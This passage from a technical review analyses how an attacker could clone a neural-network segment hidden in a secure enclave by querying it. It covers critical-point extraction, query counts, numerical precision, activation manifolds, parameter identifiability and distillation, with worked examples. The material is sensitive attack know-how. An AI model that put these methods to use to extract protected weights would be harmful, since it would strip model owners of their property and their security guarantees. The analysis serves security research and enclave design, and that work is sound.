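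Daniely and Granot also analyse an attacker who can send only non-negative inputs and needs a copy that is correct only on those inputs. A neuron's hyperplane may miss the positive half of any given axis, so the attacker has to search along all d axes instead of one. This multiplies the upper bound on the number of search queries by up to d, which is 64 in the example. If open layers that end in a ReLU precede the segment, natural activations are also non-negative and usually restricted in many other ways. But these are upper bounds for two particular procedures, so they don't prove that an attacker limited to non-negative inputs needs more queries.

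### A second hidden layer

For networks with two hidden layers, Daniely and Granot again prove that a polynomial number of queries is enough, but under stronger assumptions. The first hidden layer can't have more neurons than the network has inputs, and any slight change in a first-layer output must change the network's output. The second condition holds for most networks whose second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. A segment with 64 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 140 neurons would probably qualify, but not if its first hidden layer had 128 neurons.

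The attacker first collects critical points from both layers along one axis. To test whether a hyperplane belongs to a first-layer neuron, they follow it past each of the other hyperplanes and check that the slope still changes there. A second-layer neuron fails this test because its surface bends. Once the attacker has the first layer with the correct signs, they can solve for a z that gives the second layer any non-negative input. The remaining network has one hidden layer and non-negative inputs, and they already know how to copy that kind of network.

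This last step works just like boundary choice. An attacker who could write directly into the second layer would skip everything before it and wouldn't need the assumption about the first layer's width. Similarly, an attacker who could write directly into a shielded segment would skip the open layers in front of it.

### When an exact copy is impossible

The assumption of general position does a lot of work in these proofs. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, show what can go wrong without it. Writing σ for ReLU, their example is a network with one input and three hidden neurons,

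F(x) = σ(x − a) + σ(x − a − w) − σ(2x − 2a − w),

which is zero everywhere except for a small bump between a and a + w. Repeated halving doesn't find the bump, because the slopes at both ends and in the middle of the interval are usually all zero. The attacker has to keep sending inputs until one lands on it. If the bump is 0.001 wide and could be anywhere in an interval of length 1,000, this may take about a million queries. Since w can be as small as the designer likes, no fixed number of queries guarantees an exact copy of every network, even with complete freedom over the inputs.

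Chen and colleagues therefore aim for an approximate copy. Their algorithm copies any network with one hidden layer to within a chosen average squared error on normally distributed inputs. A bump 0.001 wide adds less than 10^−10 to that error, so the copy can leave it out. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the number of inputs and neurons, the size of the weights and biases, and the inverse of the permitted error. The proof is difficult mainly because critical points can lie too close together to separate. They show that this happens only when a group of neurons are nearly alike, and that a much smaller network can then approximate the whole group. The attacker collects changes in slope between evenly spaced points on a line, treats each as a candidate neuron, and combines the candidates by linear regression.

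A small average error on normally distributed inputs doesn't guarantee a small error on natural activations. If the open layers end in a ReLU, natural activations have no negative entries. The chance that 64 independent standard normal numbers are all non-negative is 2^−64, so a copy could satisfy the guarantee and still be wrong on every natural activation. An attacker with boundary choice can avoid this problem by centring the random inputs on natural activations they have recorded. Shifting and rescaling the inputs of a one-hidden-layer network gives another one-hidden-layer network, so the theorem still applies.

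### Chosen inputs and random examples

An attacker who runs ordinary inputs through the device and records what enters and leaves the segment must learn from random examples. In 2021, Chen and colleagues noted that nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for learning general one-hidden-layer ReLU networks from normally distributed examples. Their own algorithm needs chosen inputs, and they took this difference as a sign that choosing inputs makes learning easier.

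*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a problem called Learning with Rounding is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every network with two hidden layers from random examples, even when the examples contain no errors. Several proposed encryption schemes also assume that this problem is hard.

These results are about computing time, whereas N_obs and N_free count only queries. Suppose an attacker has unlimited computing time and knows the layout of the 64-128-64 segment, and that each parameter takes up 16 bits. They could list all 2^265,216 possible segments and eliminate every one that disagrees with a recorded reply. A candidate that is wrong on more than 1% of natural activations survives each random example with a probability below 0.99. After about 18 million examples, the chance that any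 such candidate is left is under 1%. This calculation is infeasible, but it shows that a copy that matches on 99% of natural activations doesn't require an astronomical number of queries.

*Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* compares how many queries are needed with random inputs and with chosen ones, for a single ReLU neuron. Suppose the neuron has 64 inputs and is on for one natural input in a thousand. To find its weights and bias, an attacker needs replies to 65 inputs that turn it on, which takes about 65,000 random examples. An attacker who can choose inputs needs about 1,000 queries to find one that turns the neuron on, and can then get the other 64 replies by changing that input slightly.

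Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026) prove in *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* that picking cleverly from a large collection of random inputs can't close this gap. If the neuron is on for a fraction p of inputs and the collection contains m of them, the attacker needs roughly d/(p log m) replies, up to further logarithmic factors. Squaring the size of the collection only halves this bound. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs.

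Inputs far outside the natural range can shorten the search further. If the neuron gives any weight to the first entry of z, it will turn on when that entry is either hugely positive or hugely negative. Trying both takes two queries, and 64 small changes then complete the recovery, for a total of 66 queries. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that about 1/p queries are needed even when inputs can be chosen freely, but their proof allows some replies to be wrong, possibly including all those for extreme inputs. An enclave that computes correctly would return the right replies for those inputs too.

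An attacker with boundary observation falls between free choice and random collections. They choose the network's input x, and small changes to x may move z in too few directions to reveal all 64 weights. But once they find an x that turns the neuron on, they can change it slightly instead of waiting for another random example that does. The theorem's gap between free choice and random collections therefore probably overstates the gap between N_free and N_obs.

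### Segments that stay hard to copy

Free choice of inputs doesn't make every segment easy to copy. Chen and colleagues also prove in their 2022 paper that no efficient algorithm can learn every ReLU network of a certain fixed depth, even if it can query any point in the input space. The result holds for six hidden layers under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which cryptographers have long used to justify encryption schemes. The Learning with Errors assumption gives the same result for some fixed but unspecified depth. The 2021 algorithm works for one hidden layer, and the paper leaves open whether efficient learning is possible for two to five.

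The proof hides a pseudorandom function inside the network. This is a function with a secret key whose outputs no efficient observer can distinguish from coin flips. The function takes a string of zeros and ones, but the network takes real numbers, so the construction must keep other input values from revealing more about the key. The network first converts each input to 0 or 1 according to its sign. Close to zero, where the conversion would be gradual, a separate part of the network that doesn't depend on the key forces the output to 0. An attacker can therefore work out the reply to any real-valued query from the reply to the corresponding string of bits, and the slopes near a critical point reveal nothing more about the key.

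Like the results on random examples, this is a limit on computing time. An attacker with unlimited time could try every key against a modest number of replies. The network is a worst case designed to resist learning, and there is no reason to expect training to produce anything like it. A defender therefore can't rely on the theorem to protect an ordinary trained segment, but it rules out any proof that choosing inputs at the boundary always leads to a fast attack.

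### What a full output tensor adds

The theorems on copying networks mostly assume one output, while many shielded segments return a whole tensor. *Beyond Scalar Probes* works out what the other outputs contribute. The slopes of a segment with several outputs form a matrix called the Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per input. When one neuron switches, the Jacobian changes by

Δ = J_on − J_off = c rᵀ,

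where r lists how the neuron's weighted sum responds to each input, and c lists how strongly the neuron affects each output. A matrix of this form has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

For example, suppose a first-layer neuron computes 0.5x + 2y − 5 and affects three outputs with strengths −1, 3 and 0. When it turns on, the slopes of the outputs change by (−0.5, −2), (1.5, 6) and (0, 0). Both nonzero changes give the same signature, (1, 4). An attacker who read only the third output would miss the neuron, and one who read only an output with a very weak connection might miss it because of rounding errors.

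The additional rows also help the attacker reduce measurement error. *Beyond Scalar Probes* uses singular value decomposition to find the rank-one matrix closest to the measured one. This combines all the outputs into one estimate of the signature, with more weight on outputs that respond strongly. If no rank-one matrix fits well, more than one neuron has probably switched, and the attacker can discard the measurement.

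The columns of Δ give information that a single output can't. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, every nonzero column is a multiple of c, the neuron's list of outgoing weights. This suggests copying a deep segment from both ends at once, but the columns don't determine the biases, and their signs are hard to recover. The attacker also can't tell for certain which columns come from the last layer. The paper therefore leaves an attack from both ends as an open problem.

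Once this method has a critical point, it needs 2(d + 1) queries per neuron, however many outputs the segment returns. For the 64-128-64 segment that comes to 16,640 queries, about 65 times the target of 257, not counting the search for critical points. Near one critical point, all 64 outputs give information about the same neuron, so most of the numbers in each reply are redundant. To get close to 257, each query would have to give information about many neurons.

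### Numerical precision

All the theorems so far assume exact arithmetic, but real segments round their numbers, which distorts the attacker's estimates of slopes. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, explain that the gaps between the numbers a computer can represent grow with their size. In the 16-bit format float16, the gap is about 0.001 just above 1 and about 0.008 between 8 and 16. Suppose an output is exactly 8 and has a slope of 2. If the attacker increases the input by 0.01, the output should rise to 8.02, but float16 rounds it to about 8.023, so the attacker would estimate a slope of 2.3. A larger step would reduce this error, but another neuron might switch on or off within the step.

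*Beyond Scalar Probes* measures the effect on networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. The tests simulated 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic in the network and in the attacker's slope estimates. Every method started from the same critical point, so the query counts exclude the search for it. The table gives the median results for networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The error is the largest difference between the recovered and true values of any weight or the bias, after scaling the neuron's weight vector to length 1.

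| Method | Queries per neuron (float64) | Error in float64 | Error in float32 | Error in float16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output, as in the 2020 attack | 6,268 | 1.1 × 10^−10 | 0.0041 | 0.22 |
| One row of the Jacobian | 1,570 | 5.0 × 10^−10 | 0.0039 | 0.26 |
| All rows combined | 1,570 | 1.0 × 10^−10 | 0.00082 | 0.22 |
| All rows combined, with longer steps | 55,445 | 3.1 × 10^−15 | 0.049 | 0.25 |

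In float64, every method recovers the neuron almost perfectly. Reading one row of the Jacobian takes about a quarter as many queries as the 2020 attack, and combining all the rows takes exactly as many as reading one. The saving therefore comes from how these methods measure the slopes, not from the additional outputs. The additional outputs improve accuracy in float32, where combining the rows makes the largest error about five times smaller. Combining the rows also reduced the error in the direction of the weights by a factor of about 18 on trained networks and 13 on random ones.

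Longer steps helped greatly in float64 but hurt in float32. The attacker lengthens each step until a test suggests that another neuron has switched, but rounding errors can make the test miss a switch. On trained networks, 44% of the steps that passed the test in float32 had crossed into another linear region, compared with none in float64.

None of the methods worked on trained networks in float16. Only about 1% of the attempts to isolate a single switching neuron gave a usable measurement, and even then the estimated weights typically pointed at least 48 degrees away from the true ones. Results on random networks were better, so they are a poor guide to trained ones. The float16 results for trained networks come from only 20 measurements.

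The attacker in these tests had full control over the inputs of the only hidden layer, so boundary choice doesn't solve the rounding problem. Float32 would also cause trouble in a deeper segment because errors grow from layer to layer, and the best float32 error in the table is already several hundred times larger than the first-layer error that caused problems for Carlini and colleagues. An attacker could repeat measurements at many critical points and average them, but that would take more queries, and the tests don't show how many.

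### Larger and smoother segments

Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the existing polynomial-time attacks don't apply to the larger convolutional networks they study, which compute in 16 bits and contain layers that expand their input. Width alone greatly increases the number of queries the neuron-by-neuron approach needs. For a ReLU segment with 4,096 inputs, 16,384 hidden neurons and 4,096 outputs, a size common in language models, counting unknowns gives a target of 32,769 queries. At 2(d + 1) queries per neuron, finding the local maps would take about 134 million queries, roughly 4,000 times the target. A provider that limits each device to a million queries would stop this method, but the count of unknowns doesn't rule out a better method that stays within the limit.

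The proofs of efficient copying also cover only networks with one or two hidden layers, which Daniely and Granot describe as too shallow for practical use. For deeper segments, the evidence comes from experiments on small networks, where errors and loss of control build up from layer to layer.

Smooth activation functions remove the critical points on which all these methods depend. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use, the slopes change gradually everywhere, and no pair of nearby measurements isolates one neuron. GELU adds few unknowns. It doesn't allow the rescaling that makes one parameter per neuron redundant, so the target for the 64-128-64 segment rises from 257 queries to 259. A smooth network's outputs can still determine its weights. Grillo and Montúfar cite a 1994 result by the mathematician Charles Fefferman that, under certain conditions, the complete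 input–output function of a network using the smooth function tanh determines the weights, apart from harmless symmetries. But that result assumes the attacker knows the output for every input, so it gives no number of queries.

Attention layers, which language models use to combine information from different words, need a separate analysis. They multiply activations by one another, so their output isn't affine in z even over a small region, and d + 1 queries are no longer enough to determine it there. Their parameters are also redundant in a different way. An attention layer compares words using the product of two weight matrices, and many pairs of matrices have the same product, so subtracting one parameter per neuron would give the wrong count. The guarantees for ReLU networks therefore don't carry over to a shielded transformer block.

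## Which part of the segment do natural activations reveal?

An attacker who sends only natural activations learns how the segment transforms the tensors that real inputs produce. These tensors usually fill a small part of the space of possible activations. How much of the segment's behavior stays hidden depends on the shape of that part and on where the designer cuts the network.

### The activation manifold

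A network might receive only photographs of one cup, which differ only in viewing angle and lamp brightness. Its open layers turn each photograph into an activation with 512 entries. Because the photographs vary in only two ways, the activations lie on a curved two-dimensional sheet, or manifold, inside the 512-dimensional space. The activation manifold is the manifold that contains a network's natural activations. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which is two for the cup.

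Ordinary photographs vary in many more ways, too many to list, so researchers estimate the dimension from the distances between sampled activations. On an evenly covered sheet, doubling a circle's radius quadruples the number of points inside it, and in m dimensions the factor is 2^m. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2018) applies this rule to networks that represent each image as 512 numbers. It measures distances along chains of neighbouring points, which follow the curve of the sheet. It estimates 16 dimensions for SphereFace, a face-recognition network, and 19 for ResNet-34, an image classifier. The ResNet-34 estimate ranged from 16 to 23 as the number of neighbours linked to each point varied between 4 and 15.

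Many later studies use a simpler method called TwoNN. For each activation, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. If the points nearby are evenly spread in m dimensions, the chance that this ratio exceeds t is t^(−m). In two dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points, but in ten dimensions this happens for only about one in a thousand. TwoNN estimates the dimension as the value of m that best fits the observed ratios.

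These estimates are much less reliable than they look. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that TwoNN and related estimators underestimate high dimensions, and that the error grows rapidly with the true dimension. They also point out that most layers can stretch distances by at most some fixed factor and so can't raise the true dimension of the activations, yet nearly every study finds that the estimates rise in the early layers. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022), in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, had attributed this rise to estimator error but still used the estimates to compare networks. Schulte and Rügamer reject even that use, because an error that changes from layer to layer makes comparisons between layers meaningless.

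In three language models, they traced the rise to the growing size of the activations. The distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, so their ratios moved towards 1, as in a higher-dimensional space. They also note that the true dimension of a language model's activations is zero, because prompts of limited length from a fixed vocabulary can produce only finitely many activations, and a finite set of points has dimension zero. This doesn't help an attacker, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens.

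### Curved sheets can span many dimensions

For counting queries, the number that usually matters is r, the dimension of the natural activations' linear span. This span is the smallest flat set that contains all of them, where a flat set is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through the origin. A bent wire, for example, has intrinsic dimension one, but the smallest flat set that contains it may have dimension three.

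ReLU layers bend sets in this way. Suppose the open layers take in one number x and output the pair (max(x, 0), max(−x, 0)). As x varies, the activation moves along the positive halves of the two axes. The single number x determines the activation, but no straight line contains both halves, so the activations span two dimensions. Likewise, the 68 or so directions available near a typical input in Canales-Martínez and colleagues' classifier change from one linear region to the next, so together they may span far more than 68 dimensions.

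Gong and colleagues measured how large the gap can be. They compressed SphereFace's 512-number representation to 16 numbers and tested how often the network recognised two photographs of the same person, at a setting that wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs of different people. A learned curved mapping kept the rate at 95.95%, compared with 96.74% for the full representation. Principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that kept the 16 directions with the most variation, reduced it to 32.67%. PCA needed between 64 and 128 dimensions to match the full representation. An attacker who mistook the intrinsic dimension for the dimension of the span would badly underestimate the number of queries needed.

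### An affine block on a flat set

The following derivation, which is the author's own, shows why the span matters. Take an affine block y = Az + b whose input has d entries, and suppose that the natural activations span only r dimensions. Every natural activation then has the form z = z₀ + Bt, where z₀ is one of them, B is a fixed matrix with r columns and t is a list of r numbers. The block returns

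y = (Az₀ + b) + (AB)t,

which is an affine function of r numbers, so r + 1 queries determine it. The attacker can work out z₀ and B without any queries by running the open layers on sample inputs.

For example, let every natural activation have the form (u, v, u + v), so that d = 3 and r = 2, and let the block compute 2z₁ + 5z₂ − z₃ + 4. The block returns 4 for (0, 0, 0), 5 for (1, 0, 1) and 8 for (0, 1, 1). The attacker can use these three outputs to build the copy z₁ + 4z₂ + 4, which matches the block on every natural activation. On the crafted activation (0, 0, 1), the block returns 3 and the copy returns 4. To make the copy match there too, the attacker needs a fourth query, which must use a crafted activation.

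The natural-only copy still needs three queries even if the activations are crafted. As argued earlier, fewer than d + 1 queries can't determine the block on the whole space. By the same argument, fewer than r + 1 queries, natural or crafted, can't determine it on the r-dimensional span.

If the copy has to work everywhere, the attacker needs d + 1 queries and must be able to produce activations outside the r-dimensional span of natural ones. An attacker who can write to the boundary can always do this. One who can only observe the boundary may be able to do it by feeding random noise into the open layers. If the activations reachable from any input still span only r dimensions, only an attacker who can write crafted activations to the boundary can make such a copy, and it takes d − r more queries than a copy that only has to work on natural activations.

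Similar reasoning applies to a segment with a hidden layer. If the natural activations span r dimensions, each first-layer neuron has d − r combinations of weights that no natural activation reveals. For the 64-128-64 segment with r = 20, that is 44 hidden numbers for each of 128 neurons, or 5,632 of the 16,448 unknowns. Dividing the remaining 10,816 by 64 outputs gives a target of 169 queries for a copy that works only on natural activations, compared with 257 for one that works everywhere. As before, this only counts equations and unknowns, and doesn't give a method for making the copy.

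### How much of the space do language models use?

If language models' activations spanned only a few dozen dimensions, a natural-only copy would be far easier to make than an exact one. Measurements suggest that they span many more, although the number depends on how small a variation is counted. *DOTResize* (2025) defines effective rank as the number of directions needed to cover 99% of the variance. In many early layers, Mistral-7B's activations have a far lower effective rank than Llama-3.1-8B's, although both have 4,096 entries.

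*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) examined 10 million activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The effective rank was about 60% of the width for attention outputs and about 90% for the residual stream, the running total to which each transformer block adds its result. Copying an affine block that received the attention outputs would take about 2,460 queries on the main 60% of directions and 4,097 on all of them. Restricting the copy to natural activations would therefore reduce the number of queries by less than half. An attacker who relied on an intrinsic dimension of about 20 would expect to need only 21 queries.

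Variance can also be a poor guide to which directions matter. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions carry 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries. Yet keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 29.3 to 269. Across six language models, perplexity stayed within 5% of its original value only when Quemy kept 70–90% of the dimensions. TwoNN's estimates for GPT-2's activations never rose above the low teens. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, one direction carries 99% of the variance, so an effective rank based on variance would be 1. The Llama measurement avoided this problem by excluding rare, extremely large activations.

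One of Quemy's tests resembles the situation of an attacker with an incomplete copy. It compresses an intermediate activation of GPT-2 to k dimensions, puts the result back and runs the remaining layers unchanged. Perplexity stayed within 15% of the original with about 256 dimensions at the first layer and about 384 from the fourth layer onwards. A copied segment that handled only 384 of the 768 directions correctly might therefore be usable but noticeably worse. These figures are upper limits on the number of dimensions needed, because a better compression method might need fewer.

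A copy made from only a few dimensions would lose more accuracy on some tokens than on others. At GPT-2's final layer, 34% of tokens remained predictable with only eight dimensions, while 39%, mostly rare tokens, needed more than 128. Such a copy could look accurate on common words but fail on names and technical terms.

Quemy also nudged the final activation by 5% of its typical size and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. Nudges along the eight directions with the most variance moved them by 0.12 nats on average, random nudges by 0.56, and nudges along the eight most influential directions by 6.0. The next layer is therefore least sensitive to the directions in which natural activations vary most. If natural activations barely move in an influential direction, rounding errors can easily swamp the change in output. Crafting an activation with a large step in that direction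 can make the change large enough to measure accurately. Crafted activations may therefore improve a copy even when natural ones would be enough without rounding errors.

### Can a limited set of inputs determine the weights?

A ReLU segment's behaviour on a limited set of inputs is sometimes enough to determine its weights, and therefore its behaviour on all other inputs. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) proves that if two networks have the same layout, give the same outputs on a set of inputs Ω, and both meet four conditions, their parameters are the same apart from the order and scale of the hidden neurons.

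First, each hidden layer's weight vectors must be linearly independent, so no hidden layer can have more neurons than the layer before it. Second, every hidden neuron must switch somewhere in the interior of the set of activations that reaches it, and the switch must affect the output. Third, the kinks caused by later layers must not fill a whole hyperplane within that set, or they would look like the kinks of an earlier neuron.

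The interior of a set contains the points from which one can move a little in every direction without leaving the set. A recorded sample of natural activations has no interior because it is a finite list of points. A manifold with a dimension below d, such as the surface of a solid ball, has none either, so the theorem doesn't apply to either case. If all four conditions hold on even a very small ball around one activation, agreement inside the ball implies agreement on the whole space, and an attacker who can explore the ball doesn't need extreme inputs. In a trained network, however, few neurons may switch inside a small ball.

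Bona-Pellissier and colleagues use a one-neuron network to show that queries can fail to reveal a neuron's bias if the neuron never switches. The network computes max(x + a, 0) − a for some positive a. For every x ≥ 1, it returns x, whatever the value of a. At x = −5, it returns −2 if a is 2 and −5 if a is 10, so a query there distinguishes the two values. But a copy used only on inputs above 1 can match the network without the correct bias.

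Other theorems relax the condition on width. Grillo and Montúfar show that nearly every layout, including those with layers that expand, has some networks whose parameters can be identified, but they assume that the function is known on the whole input space. In *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, Stock and Gribonval (2021) prove that some bounded set of inputs determines the parameters of a network with one hidden layer if and only if no two neurons switch between on and off at the same hyperplane and no group of neurons has contributions that cancel out when all are on. The bounded set must contain critical points of every neuron, and the natural activations may not.

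They also prove that at most (d + 1)(h + 1) well-chosen points locally determine the parameters of a network with d inputs and h hidden neurons, if no two neurons share a hyperplane and every neuron is connected to both the inputs and the outputs. "Locally" means that the network's replies at these points rule out all other parameters close to the true ones, but perhaps not distant ones. For 64 inputs and 128 neurons, the limit is 8,385 points. The right points depend on the secret weights, so an attacker doesn't know them in advance.

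A manifold without an interior can still reveal all the weights if it curves enough. Suppose the natural activations form a circle in the plane. A neuron with two inputs changes state along a straight line, and if that line crosses the circle, the attacker can find the two crossing points. These points determine the line, and therefore the neuron's weights and bias up to scale, even though the circle has only one dimension. If the line misses the circle, the neuron never changes state on natural activations, and its bias stays hidden. By contrast, a flat set with fewer than d dimensions always hides some weights in the first layer.

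### What real inputs reveal in practice

The matrix of responses to parameter changes that defines the functional dimension can also be used to test how much a sample of inputs reveals. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) proves that the sample determines the parameters locally if the rank of this matrix equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. An owner who knows the weights can calculate the rank separately for natural and random activations. An attacker can calculate it for a candidate copy and use the result to decide whether to send more queries.

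*Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) measured this rank on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The maximum rank over all possible inputs was close to the number of parameters. On real digits the rank was lower, both for the training images and for new ones, and it fell during training. Corrupted or highly random inputs could raise it to the maximum. This is the most direct evidence that unnatural inputs can reveal parameters that natural ones leave hidden.

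These experiments varied the images fed to a whole network and didn't test activations at an internal boundary. Part of the gap may also arise simply because some pixels near the edge are black in every training image, so the weights attached to them can't affect the output until an image has those pixels lit. Something similar happens in a shielded segment if a neuron in the last open layer is off for all natural inputs. In the 64-128-64 segment, ten such neurons would hide 1,280 of the first layer's weights, and a copy used only on natural inputs could set them all to zero without losing accuracy.

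Crafted activations may not reveal everything either. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) showed that the highest possible rank varies between networks with the same layout. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) estimated this rank for 5,000 parameter choices in each of several layouts. The share of networks that reached full rank rose with width and fell with depth. In a deep, narrow segment, some combinations of weights may therefore have no effect on the output for any input, so an attacker could not recover them and would not need them to clone the segment.

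### Activations that can't be negative

When the open layers end in a ReLU, every natural activation lies in the nonnegative orthant, meaning that all its entries are zero or more. The orthant has a large interior, so single entries can still be varied even if negative values are banned. The same is true of the inputs to a deeper layer.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give an example in which the orthant is enough. The first layer of their network can produce any pair of nonnegative numbers. The next layer has two neurons, which compute z₁ − z₂ − 1 and −z₁ + 2z₂ + 2. The first neuron's switching line passes through (2, 1) and the second's through (4, 1), and both points are inside the orthant. The network meets all four conditions of the theorem, so its outputs determine its parameters.

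A simple rule, again the author's own derivation, identifies the neurons that never switch inside the orthant. If a neuron's weights and bias are all positive, it is always on, and if they are all negative, it is always off. If they include both a positive and a negative number, the neuron must switch somewhere, because its weighted sum is close to the bias near the origin and has the same sign as an axis's weight far out along that axis.

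A neuron with d inputs has d weights and one bias. If each is independently as likely to be positive as negative, the chance that all d + 1 have the same sign is 2 × 2^(−(d+1)) = 2^(−d). With three inputs, one neuron in eight would never switch, and with 64 inputs, the chance is about 5 × 10^(−20). Trained weights aren't independent, and training could push many of them toward the same sign, so the true share may be higher. But for a wide layer, excluding negative values is unlikely to hide many neurons by itself.

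The limited size of natural activations probably hides more neurons than their signs do. A neuron that computes 0.01z₁ − 0.01z₂ − 5 turns on only when z₁ exceeds z₂ by more than 500. If natural entries never exceed 10, the neuron is off for every real input, even though it passes the sign test. The crafted activation (600, 0) turns it on. An attacker has to find such neurons to make an exact copy, but not to make a natural-only copy.

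Natural activations also fill only part of the orthant. If the last open layer has more neurons than the network has inputs, its outputs form thin pieces with no interior. If there is only one open layer and it has no more neurons than the network has inputs, an attacker who can choose any x can usually reach the whole orthant, but the pixel values needed may be far outside the permitted range.

### Cutting before or after the activation function

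A designer can place the ReLU in the last open layer or make it the first operation inside the enclave. The choice doesn't affect the assembled network's predictions, but it changes what crafted activations can do. The comparison below is the author's own.

If the ReLU is outside the shielded segment, the first operation inside is a multiplication by secret weights. An attacker can then use a crafted activation to feed negative entries directly into that multiplication. This can switch off even the persistent neurons that stay on for every nonnegative input.

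If the ReLU is inside the enclave, the attacker can still send negative entries, but the enclave replaces them with zeros before it uses any secret weight. The crafted activations (3, −1, 2) and (3, −50, 2) therefore get the same reply as (3, 0, 2). Every attacker is effectively limited to nonnegative values, and a copy that is correct on the nonnegative orthant is correct on the whole space. By the rule of signs, this limit hides very few neurons in a wide layer. Attackers can also still send large positive values or unnatural combinations of positive values.

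After a GELU, every entry of a natural activation is at least about −0.17, rather than at least zero as after a ReLU. Entries that a ReLU would set to exactly zero can therefore still vary a little. For an input of −5, however, GELU returns about −0.0000014, and rounding in the later layers will usually hide a change that small. In practice, an observer gains little control over these entries, whereas an attacker with boundary choice can set them to any value.

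Smooth segments also differ from ReLU segments in theory. GELU, attention and the usual normalisation formulas are all analytic, meaning that a power series describes them exactly near any point. If two analytic functions agree on a ball, however small, they agree everywhere. In exact arithmetic, if the natural activations fill such a ball, a smooth segment's outputs on them would therefore determine its outputs on all crafted activations too. Rounding makes this nearly useless to an attacker. For example, a GELU neuron with a weighted sum of −10 contributes less than 10^(−22) to the next layer, and rounding would hide its effect on any ordinary computer.

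### Residual streams and normalisation

A cut through the residual stream of a transformer puts no restriction on signs, because blocks add both positive and negative numbers to the stream. But most transformer blocks begin by normalising the stream, which removes some of the attacker's freedom. A common method, RMSNorm, divides a tensor by the square root of the average of its squared entries, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13). LayerNorm subtracts the average entry first, so (3, 4) and (103, 104) both become (−1, 1). But batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use, applies the same affine map to every input after training, so it discards information only if one of its scale factors is zero.

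Suppose the enclave applies RMSNorm to z and then multiplies by secret weights. RMSNorm puts every crafted activation on a sphere of radius √d, where d is the activation's width, apart from a tiny correction that prevents division by zero. Sending a huge value in one entry no longer guarantees that a neuron will switch, because no normalised entry can exceed √d, or 64 for a width of 4,096. For a neuron with weight vector w and bias b, the weighted sum always lies between b − √d‖w‖ and b + √d‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If |b| is larger than √d‖w‖, no activation can switch the neuron, and the attacker doesn't need its threshold.

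Normalisation removes very little else. The attacker can still choose any direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, while natural activations cover only some directions well. An affine map after RMSNorm still takes d + 1 queries to copy everywhere, because points on the sphere span all d dimensions. After LayerNorm it takes d queries, because the entries of each normalised vector add up to zero, so the vectors span only d − 1 dimensions.

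In a segment with several residual blocks, the scale of z does matter. Write N for the normalisation and F₁ and F₂ for what two successive blocks add to the stream. The segment returns

y = z + F₁(N(z)) + F₂(N(z + F₁(N(z)))).

If the attacker multiplies z by 10, the first block still receives the same normalised tensor and adds the same amount. The second block receives a different mixture, because z is now ten times as large relative to the first block's contribution. The attacker knows both values of z and can subtract each from its reply, so any remaining difference between the replies comes entirely from the second block. Natural activations are unlikely to include such a pair, since real inputs rarely produce two tensors that differ only in scale.

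Because of rounding, moderate changes of scale are more useful to the attacker than extreme ones. In float16, numbers between 512 and 1,024 are 0.5 apart, so if z has entries of that size, the enclave's reply will lose any contribution from the blocks that is much smaller than 0.5.

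## Do off-distribution probes help train a copy that works on ordinary inputs?

An attacker whose copy only has to work on ordinary inputs can record the segment's outputs for many activations and train a new network to reproduce them, without recovering the segment's weights. Engineers routinely use this method, called knowledge distillation, on their own models to train a "student" network, usually a smaller one, to imitate a "teacher". Distillation experiments are the best evidence on which activations are worth sending, although nearly all of them vary the inputs to a whole network rather than to a hidden layer.

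### Where a trained copy makes its errors

In exact arithmetic, an attacker who solves equations for the weights can use queries from anywhere, as long as they give enough independent equations. An attacker who trains a copy has to care where the queries lie. They choose a distribution D of activations and adjust the copy ĝ to make the average squared error

L = E over z in D of ‖g(z) − ĝ(z)‖²

as small as possible. A copy that is too simple to match g everywhere has to be wrong somewhere, and training pushes the errors to places where D has few activations.

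Suppose a segment takes a number z and returns |z|, which requires two ReLU neurons, while the copy can only be a straight line. Natural activations lie between 0 and 10. If the attacker sends only natural activations, the copy learns to return z, which is correct for all of them. If the attacker sends numbers spread evenly between −10 and 10, the best straight line is the constant 5, which is off by 2.5 on average for natural activations. The negative probes made the copy worse on natural activations even though the segment's replies to them were correct. A copy with two ReLU neurons could have matched both halves, so the negative probes would have used up queries without making it less accurate.

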